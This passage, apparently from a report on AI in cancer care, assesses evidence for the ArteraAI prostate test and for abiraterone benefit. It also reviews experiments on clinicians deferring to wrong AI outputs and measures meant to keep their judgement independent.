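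The results also show how a prognosis can hide a treatment effect. Marker-positive men did worse than marker-negative men on radiotherapy alone, but seemed to do slightly better when both groups also had hormone therapy. A prognostic model trained on the whole trial, where half of the men had hormone therapy, would have estimated risks of about 9% and 7% for the two groups. A doctor would see almost no difference between them, even though hormone therapy prevented about one metastasis per ten marker-positive men treated and perhaps one per 200 marker-negative men.

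Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer did not benefit, which goes further than their data. In the marker-negative group, the confidence interval runs from 2.8 points of harm to 3.7 points of benefit. The drugs' effect also did not differ significantly between marker-positive and marker-negative men for overall survival (p = 0.23) or survival without metastasis (p = 0.31). The researchers reasonably explain that 78% of the deaths were not from prostate cancer, which would dilute any effect of the drugs. Deaths from prostate cancer did follow the expected pattern, falling from 12.7% to 2.6% in marker-positive men and from 6.5% to 5.3% in the others. But these results do not yet show whether the test can help a man live longer.

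### When risk and predicted benefit disagree

The commercial test reports both a prognosis and a prediction of benefit from hormone therapy, and the two can seem to conflict. The Australian trial ASTuTE records what doctors and patients do with these results. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first 200 men. The test result changed the decision about hormone therapy for 55 of them, and 52 of those changes were from yes to no.

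Of the 30 marker-positive men, 17 did not receive hormone therapy. Twelve of the 13 men with a ten-year metastasis risk below 3% went without it, while 12 of the other 17, whose risk was 3–10%, received it. Wegener and colleagues observe that people overwhelmingly relied on the prognosis when it conflicted with the predicted benefit.

This can be quite rational, even though it may look like the error of treating by prognosis. The marker-positive men who went without hormone therapy had a median ten-year risk of metastasis of 2.5%. If the drugs reduce that by about two-thirds, as in RTOG 9408, the gain is roughly 1.7 percentage points, or one metastasis avoided for every 60 men treated. Those who chose the drugs had a median risk of 5.1%, so the same relative reduction would avoid one metastasis for about every 30 men treated. Both estimates are rough, partly because researchers trained the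 prognostic score on trials in which many men had already had hormone therapy. Modern radiotherapy may also reduce the benefit of adding the drugs. A doctor needs to know both the patient's risk and the relative reduction, because even a large relative reduction is worth little to someone whose risk is very small.

ASTuTE has no outcome results yet and no control group. Artera was a research partner in the trial, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

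### Abiraterone in STAMPEDE

Artera's prognostic score, which ranks men by risk, is now also used to guide treatment with a different drug, abiraterone. This drug blocks testosterone production throughout the body, including in the tumour. Trials on the British STAMPEDE platform showed that adding it to standard treatment helps men with high-risk prostate cancer that has not spread. Researchers then asked whether men with high scores benefited more than other men.

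The Institute of Cancer Research's press release *ASCO 2025* (2025) reports that about 25% of the men were marker-positive. Among them, abiraterone cut the five-year risk of death from 17% to 9%. Among marker-negative men, the risk fell from 7% to 4%. According to the release, this smaller drop was neither statistically nor clinically significant, and these men would do well on standard treatment alone.

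Those figures do not establish that the drug works differently in the two groups. A fall from 17% to 9% is a relative reduction of 47%, and a fall from 7% to 4% is a relative reduction of 43%. Rounding makes both percentages uncertain, but they are about what one would expect if abiraterone nearly halved the risk of death for everyone and the test only identified the men at higher risk.

The better evidence is for metastasis-free survival, the share of men alive without distant metastases. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,137 men. In the 268 with scores in the top quarter of the scale, abiraterone raised five-year metastasis-free survival from 62% to 81% (hazard ratio 0.47). In the other 869, it rose from 82% to 84% (hazard ratio 0.83). The interaction between score and treatment was significant (p =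 0.02), so on this outcome the high-risk men seem to have had a larger relative benefit as well as a larger absolute one, and treating by prognosis would select the men who benefit more.

The way the cut-off was chosen weakens the result. According to UroToday's conference report *ASCO 2025* (2025), the usual cut-off put 89% of the men in the high-risk group, so the team searched for the one that best separated men by their benefit from abiraterone and chose the top quarter. Such a search also picks up chance differences, so it tends to overstate the interaction. Nicholas James, who presented the work, acknowledged the problem and said that comparable trials for checking the result were lacking. Parker and colleagues call the cut-off "previously-established", but the team had found it in largely the same men.

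The results also differ by outcome. OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates*, a summary of the 2026 paper, reports a similar pattern for overall survival and prostate cancer deaths but not for time to distant metastasis. In RTOG 9408, the interaction appeared for distant metastasis but not for overall survival. The scores and drugs were different, so these findings do not contradict each other, but they are a reason for a new trial with one outcome chosen in advance. *Digital Pathology-Based Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Scores and Outcomes* (Feng, Smith and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a related drug, apalutamide. It found a significant interaction with the score (p = 0.01) in men whose cancer had become resistant to hormone therapy but had not spread.

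The distinction matters in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) did not fund abiraterone for the 8,400 men diagnosed each year with this stage of disease. The Institute of Cancer Research argues that the test strengthens the case for funding because fewer men would need the drug. If the published death rates are accurate, treating the 2,100 marker-positive men would prevent about 168 deaths within five years, and treating the 6,300 marker-negative men would prevent about 189. The second figure could be largely due to chance, since the difference in death rates behind it was not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that the drug does nothing for marker-negative men.

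### What the FDA authorised and what the test claims

On 31 July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software ArteraAI Prostate. The order (FDA, 2025) covers estimates of the ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. These are meant to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions" alongside other clinical information. The order contains no claim about who benefits from hormone therapy or abiraterone. The software also differs from the models in the trials. According to the FDA's decision summary, it uses only the slide images, and any clinical data the laboratory enters are just printed on the report.

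The supporting study followed 886 men at three US sites. A copy of the summary published by Innolitics gives ten-year metastasis risks of 28.1%, 6.6% and 3.3% in the high, intermediate and low categories. In the high category, the risk was 33.4% after radiotherapy and 23.1% under active surveillance, where doctors monitor the cancer and hold back treatment. The risk was probably higher after radiotherapy because doctors chose it for men with worse disease, not because it caused metastases. Only 24 high-risk men were under surveillance. The figures support using the software to rank men by risk within each treatment, which is all that the FDA needed for a prognostic device.

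Artera's commercial product has a very similar name, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, and Artera makes broader claims for it. A brochure from May 2025 offers the same kinds of risk estimate, a prediction of benefit from short-term hormone therapy, and "abiraterone insights" for men at higher risk. According to the brochure, one facility in Florida performs the test on slides and clinical data, and the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. The brochure also cites a recommendation in US cancer guidelines for the hormone therapy prediction, which is supported by randomised evidence from RTOG 9408. The abiraterone claim rests mainly on the STAMPEDE analysis, whose cut-off was found by searching.

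The two products are easy to mix up. The Urology Times (2025) article on the FDA decision also included a quotation praising a test that can "pick out the people who will respond best to abiraterone". The FDA had authorised only the risk estimates, but a doctor could easily conclude from the article that the agency had also assessed the claim about abiraterone.

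## How clinicians come to defer to AI outputs

Deference means following an output in place of one's own judgement of the case, and it helps the patient only if the output is better than that judgement. A doctor who believes that the FDA has checked a claim about a test has a good reason to rely on that claim. Relying on an output can be sensible even without a regulator's approval, since some models predict better than the doctors who use them. Automation bias is narrower than deference, because it appears only when a clinician has evidence against the automated advice and gives that evidence too little weight.

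Researchers usually test for automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong outputs and recording what they do. These experiments use imaginary patients or patients whose treatment ended long ago, because misleading clinicians about people in their care would be unethical.

### Failing to learn from patients' results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors eventually notice a bad classification when their patients' results fail to match it. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform imagined treating a rare disease with a drug that was still in development and had not been proven to work. They read that an AI had classified each patient as "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to the drug. This false classification amounts to a claim about a treatment-predictive marker.

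Each physician saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each patient they decided whether to give the drug, and the screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

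| | Drug works equally well in both groups | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 patients labeled "lowly sensitive" but only 3 labeled "highly sensitive". Withholding the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and believed it worked.

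Part of the explanation is that the label changed the evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 48% of "lowly sensitive" patients, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough tally of recoveries under each label would have thought the AI was right. Physicians could see the error only by comparing treated patients across the two labels, where the recovery rate was 70% for both.

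This cannot explain the second experiment, in which treatment made no difference to anyone's recovery. Vinas and colleagues point to an illusion of causality, in which people tend to credit a drug when most patients get it and most recover. In both experiments the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that figure without subtracting the recovery rate among untreated patients. People make this mistake without AI, but the false classification accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the two labels.

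Sixty patients are also too few to show clearly that two groups respond equally. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Equal recovery rates in groups this small are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction, so a physician who trusted the label at the start had some grounds to keep trusting it. The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. With about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients and no difference between them, an effect of more than about 23 points was unlikely, but the ratings were 47 and 68.

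The physicians were not told whether the AI had been validated, and they probably assumed it had. Because the disease was invented, they had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, but argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. The experiments had no group that received the same labels from another source, and an earlier version with internet volunteers found the same pattern without explicitly presenting the labels as AI-based. The physicians may therefore have been deferring to labels in general rather than to AI specifically. In the first experiment, physicians who thought well of AI did not follow the labels significantly more than the others.

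Clinicians get much worse feedback than this in real care. An oncologist in our radiotherapy study would wait six months for each patient's result and then have to remember what the model had predicted.

### Starting from a suggested category

An AI output can also affect a doctor's initial interpretation of the evidence. People who see a suggested answer tend to keep their own answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) studied this in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. Every mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, which the radiologists believed an AI had produced. BI-RADS is a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, and it helps determine whether the woman needs a biopsy, a follow-up scan or nothing. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to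 trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
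| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even radiologists with more than 15 years of practice were right, on average, in fewer than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was misleading. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

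Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the study cannot show how the same radiologists would have done unaided on the 12 misleading cases. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false marks clearly influenced the least experienced readers, although each group had only three readers.

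A risk estimate leaves more room for judgement than a category does, but it can mislead in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. A language model generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the correct answers. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Every resident saw some cases with a suitable estimate and others with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

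The ten junior residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check-up, in 77% of cases when the AI's risk estimates were suitable and in 45% when they were wrong. In malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, so falsely low risk estimates led them to mishandle about half of the cancers. The accuracy of the ten senior residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, barely changed (91% with suitable estimates and 89% with wrong ones).

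Surprisingly, residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted wrong outputs better than radiologists with 15 years' experience did in the mammography study, most likely because the errors shown to the residents were easier to spot. The residents read a written description of the findings instead of interpreting an image, and a typical wrong estimate was 41 points off. Senior residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5. Junior residents gave them 3, compared with 4 for the suitable estimates, so they seem to have had some doubts but often followed the wrong estimates anyway.

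The study's measure of automation bias is also generous. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which includes mistakes that a junior resident would have made alone. The comparison between suitable and wrong estimates is more reliable, but without a group that saw no estimates, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from good estimates helping and how much from bad ones misleading. Physicians who receive deliberately harmful AI advice often follow it and rarely notice the manipulation, according to a 2026 preprint that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

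A reassuring output may even stop a doctor from looking for contrary evidence, so the doctor may have none to discount. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers looked at those cases less often and for less time.

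### Revising a prognosis

A prognosis can influence treatment only if the doctor revises what they expect to happen and then acts on the revision. Studies suggest that doctors revise their expectations quite readily but do not always change their decisions.

Immunotherapy gives long-term benefit to 20–30% of people with metastatic lung cancer, and doctors would like to identify them in advance. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, built models to predict this from the records of 2,396 patients. They asked 20 physicians, ten of them lung cancer specialists, to assess 100 past patients. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each patient, for a total of 200 assessments. The physicians predicted whether the treatment would control the disease, meaning the cancer would shrink or at least not progress. They answered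 first from the clinical data and any available images, and again after seeing the model's prediction and an explanation of it.

Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and sensitivity (the share of patients with controlled disease whom the physicians identified) rose from 72% to 87%. But the disease was controlled in 65 of the 100 patients, so predicting control for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. For patients whose cancer progressed, physicians wrongly predicted control in about 71% of assessments before they saw the output and about 76% afterwards, as calculated from the published figures. The output mainly made the physicians more optimistic, which improved their accuracy because most of the patients did well. False optimism could expose patients to side effects and expense from a drug that does not help them.

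Specialists and non-specialists also agreed with each other more often after seeing the output. Their agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Hospitals might welcome the consistency, but a second opinion is a weaker check when both doctors have seen the same prediction.

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 US oncologists three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live, and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss wishes for future care. They then saw a survival prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it differed by no more than a third from a benchmark derived from a published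 prognostic index.

After oncologists saw the algorithm's prediction, the share of their estimates that were accurate rose from 55% to 76%. The predictions were ranges around the benchmark used to judge accuracy, so this increase reflects how many oncologists adopted the figure they had just seen. The effect depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy rose to 82% when the prediction gave life expectancy in months, and to 88% when it also compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. Accuracy was only 57% when the prediction gave the comparison alone, such as "a poor prognosis" relative to those patients.

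The oncologists changed only about 1% of their recommendations on either question after seeing the prediction. For the patient with the worst outlook, 94% had already recommended palliative care, so there was little room for an increase. But only 43% had recommended it for the patient with the best outlook, although guidelines support it for all three patients. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to their earlier decisions, or that the new estimates did not cross the threshold at which they would have acted differently.

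Treatment recommendations can be similarly stable. In *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, surgeons answered questions about when to operate on stomach cancer, then answered them again with a chatbot's answers in view. Their answers became somewhat more cautious and closer to official guidelines, but the changes were not always statistically significant. By contrast, the prostate test in the ASTuTE trial changed more than a quarter of decisions about hormone therapy. It may have had much more influence than a general estimate of survival because it addressed the treatment the men were considering.

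Many evaluations of prognostic tools do not measure effects on treatment. *A Multi-Reader Multi-Case Controlled Clinical Trial* (2025) is a protocol for measuring how much a computer tool improves doctors' predictions about bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. Better predictions would be useful, but they would not show whether the tool changes who has surgery or chemotherapy.

### Time, records and default orders

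Checking an output takes time, and saving time is often a reason for using the software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% in the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. A clinic that also required a full independent reading of every case would lose much of that saving. Radiologists in the trial also found more cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it), so less human work does not necessarily mean worse care. Less checking is more dangerous when a model is still under study and its error rate is unknown.

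Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one medical AI specialist. Most welcomed AI tools and mentioned less work and more reliable diagnosis. They also raised overreliance and less critical review of results as effects of using the tools. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these effects are, but they suggest that clinicians also defer to AI outside experiments.

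Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill a doctor needs to disagree with it. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the study does not prove that AI caused the decline.

An AI output can also stay in a patient's record after the decision it was meant to inform. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on stored images. If the first radiologist dismissed a finding, a doctor who opens the scan a year later sees the mark but may not see why it was dismissed. Similarly, a class such as "hyperinflammatory" could stay in a patient's notes after it no longer applies.

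Default orders could influence clinicians more than suggestions do. Suppose the hospital's software in the radiotherapy study opened a palliative care referral, with radiotherapy left unticked, whenever a prediction fell below 50%. An oncologist who agreed would click once, while one who disagreed would have to change the order and perhaps explain why. The experiments above tested only suggestions, so it is uncertain how many decisions such a design would change.

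### Fear of liability

In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% reported stress from fear of a lawsuit, making it the third most common source of stress. AI gives radiologists a new reason for this fear, because if they miss a brain bleed that the software marked, the patient's lawyer can point to the warning they overrode.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits as potential jurors. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Four groups received different information about AI, and a control group received none.

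According to the summary by Xi and Shroff (2025), participants were more inclined to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found the abnormality. They were less inclined to do so if they saw data on the AI's precision. This makes sense because a warning is weaker evidence that the radiologist was careless if the software often gives false alarms.

The concern extends beyond missed findings on scans. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a physician who had received AI advice on a drug dose. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) review the American evidence in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* and conclude that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Their own randomised trial extends the question to legal systems where court-appointed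 experts decide instead of jurors.

The way a hospital organises the work can also affect how jurors judge a radiologist's mistake. In a study by researchers at Penn State and two other universities, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read rather than a single read. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, law professor Brian Sheppard, one of the researchers, says hospitals could use such results when choosing a workflow or deciding whether to settle a case.

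These experiments measure jurors' opinions, not doctors' behavior. Most malpractice disputes never reach a jury, and those that do involve expert witnesses and long argument. Still, doctors may respond to the legal risk they perceive, even if the actual risk is different. In imaging, this mostly pushes radiologists to follow up AI alarms, because following up a false alarm exposes them to less liability than dismissing a correct one.

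The safer choice is less clear with a prognosis. If an oncologist gives radiotherapy despite a predicted survival of 30% and the patient has severe side effects, the prediction could count against the oncologist. If the oncologist withholds it because of the prediction and the patient dies, the family could object that the model was unproven. The study records every prediction and treatment choice, so a complaint in either case could cite records showing whether the oncologist followed the model.

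### Two error rates

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists chose a wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where they were shown the correct one. Sánchez describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently did not benefit from much of what the model could do, although some may have asked it poor questions and never seen the better answer.

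A single figure for how often clinicians follow AI therefore reveals little. It is more useful to calculate two rates from cases in which the clinician gives an answer before seeing the output:

- *s*, the rate of switching to wrong advice: of the cases where the clinician was right and the output is wrong, the share in which the clinician changes to the wrong answer.
- *f*, the rate of failing to switch to right advice: of the cases where the clinician was wrong and the output is right, the share in which the clinician keeps the wrong answer.

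Suppose the oncologists in the radiotherapy study first write down whether they expect each of the 1,000 patients to be alive in six months, and are right about 650. If the model's 70% counts as "alive" and its 30% as "dead", the model is right about 700. If the oncologists and the model make their mistakes independently, the model is right and the oncologist wrong for 245 patients, and the reverse is true for 195. After the oncologists have seen the output, the number of correct forecasts is

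650 + 245 × (1 − *f*) − 195 × *s*.

| What the oncologists do | *s* | *f* | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 0% | 100% | 650 |
| Switch in half of all disagreements | 50% | 50% | 675 |
| Always follow the model | 100% | 0% | 700 |
| Usually switch only when the model is right | 20% | 20% | 807 |

Following the model every time adds 50 correct forecasts, because the model is slightly more accurate than the oncologists. Being able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones adds 157. If the model were right about only 600 patients, following it every time would reduce the number of correct forecasts by 50.

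The lung cancer study gives an idea of how well physicians can make this distinction. Physicians followed 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions. Specialists followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones and non-specialists 63.6%, even though all of them saw an explanation of each output. If these percentages cover only cases where the physician had first disagreed, *f* was about 26%, while *s* was 72% for specialists and 64% for non-specialists. If they also include cases where the physician already agreed with the model, fewer physicians changed their minds. Either way, specialists followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones. They also followed wrong suggestions more often than non-specialists did, whereas in the imaging studies experience gave some protection. Specialists can check a mark on a scan against the image, but they can't tell from a patient's file whether a prediction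 about the future is wrong.

### From simulated cases to practice

Wrong outputs were much more common in these experiments than they would be with a good model, making up 12 of the 50 suggestions in the mammography study and about half of the estimates in the study of residents. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and clinicians who would otherwise have been right accept half of those errors, at most 2.5% of all patients would get a wrong answer because of deference. But clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so experiments with frequent errors may underestimate *s*.

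Simulated cases also remove most of the ways a doctor might discover a mistake, such as examining the patient, ordering another test or asking a colleague. But real oncologists are also tired, short of time and responsible for what happens, and the experiments don't reproduce those conditions either. People may also behave better when they know researchers are watching. In the study by Parikh and colleagues, oncologists recommended palliative care and planning discussions more often than doctors do in practice, even before they saw any prediction.

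Evidence from live decisions is scarce. Cancer hospitals often decide on treatment in a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a 2026 review, cites a study of such meetings in which AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. These figures do not show whether the changes were improvements. In the other 86%, the AI could often have agreed with the doctors, and the doctors could sometimes have rejected a better suggestion.

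## Measures meant to keep clinical judgement independent

Hospitals, developers and researchers have proposed several ways to stop clinicians from following wrong AI outputs. A warning that made clinicians distrust every output would do this, but it would also make them reject correct ones. A useful measure makes clinicians less likely to switch to wrong advice, without making them reject so much correct advice that patients are worse off overall.

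### Explanations shown with the output

Some software shows what most influenced its output, for example by colouring parts of a scan. A clinician who sees that the software relied on something irrelevant should discount the output.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions reduces the harm when those predictions are biased. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, with possible causes including pneumonia and heart failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI predictions and 231 did not. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points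 when the predictions were systematically biased, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce this harm.

Later tests of similar explanations have also been disappointing. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the prediction came with an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

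Language models can now explain a prediction in full sentences, which may be more persuasive than a coloured image. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. A written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. A prediction alone raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

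The same study gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct diagnoses for a wrong prediction to change. Replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not affect accuracy.

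The doctors also left much of the AI's help unused. Their accuracy rose to about 33% with it, but would have been about 79% if they had copied every suggestion. Written explanations seemed to help them judge when they were likely to be right, as the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Explanations may work better when a clinician can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) studied people looking for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, where an explanation can direct the reader to a visible feature. A prognosis has no such feature to check. In the radiotherapy study, the software could give fast tumour growth as the reason for a 30% estimate, and the oncologist could confirm the growth. Neither the explanation nor the check would reveal that every past patient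 had received radiotherapy, or that the model did not use the patient's weight.

### A judgement recorded before the output appears

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is meant to reduce anchoring, but it made little difference to doctors' final accuracy in a study by Xu and colleagues. The study randomly assigned participants to judge each image either before or after seeing the AI output, and both groups then reconsidered their answers.

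Seeing the AI first seemed to make doctors more deferential, which the study defined as being right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential doctors rose most, by 19 percentage points, among those who saw written explanations. That is roughly four people, because the study divided 153 doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 per combination. Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting the clinician answer first, although they also report that showing the AI first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

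Recording a judgement first also lets researchers measure *s* and *f*. If each oncologist in the radiotherapy study entered an expected outcome and a preferred treatment before seeing the prediction, the team could count how often the prediction changed the plan. But the extra step takes time with every patient, and a hurried oncologist might enter anything to reach the next screen. Committing to an answer could also make a doctor slower to abandon it when the model is right.

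### Training in the limits of AI

Training should help clinicians recognise plausible AI mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), tested whether trained doctors can do this. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For 22 physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unchanged.

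Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

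If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was 28 points on the reasoning score, about twice the average loss across all cases. Use of the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, and van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites the trial as a clear demonstration of it. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because the group with unchanged advice got useful help in all six cases and the group with altered advice in only three. The second group would probably have scored lower even if it had ignored every error. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

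The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that a 20-hour course does not prevent the problem, but not whether the course reduces it. Training may do more to help doctors use correct outputs. Access to GPT-4 alone made little difference in the trial mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites more recent work suggesting that trained doctors benefit more.

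### Ratings of reliability and missing inputs

A general course cannot teach doctors which individual outputs will be wrong, so in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested adding a reliability rating to each recommendation. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Unlike in the first trial, both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

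Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best experimental result for any of these measures, probably because the rating gave physicians new information about the case. But deliberate errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. Models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and a green light beside it could make a doctor less careful.

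For a prognosis, the software could run a second model and show any disagreement between the two. The woman with a slow tumour and falling weight would then have two estimates, 70% and 30%, and her oncologist would know that neither was reliable. If the software had only the tumour-growth model, it could at least display "weight not recorded", so that the oncologist would know to measure it. The software could also show the probability of a sepsis or ARDS class alongside the class itself.

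The two trials did not test warnings about missing inputs. Such warnings would also become less effective if they appeared for nearly every patient. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that frequent false alarms make clinicians trust and respond to alerts less.

### A risk estimate without a treatment recommendation

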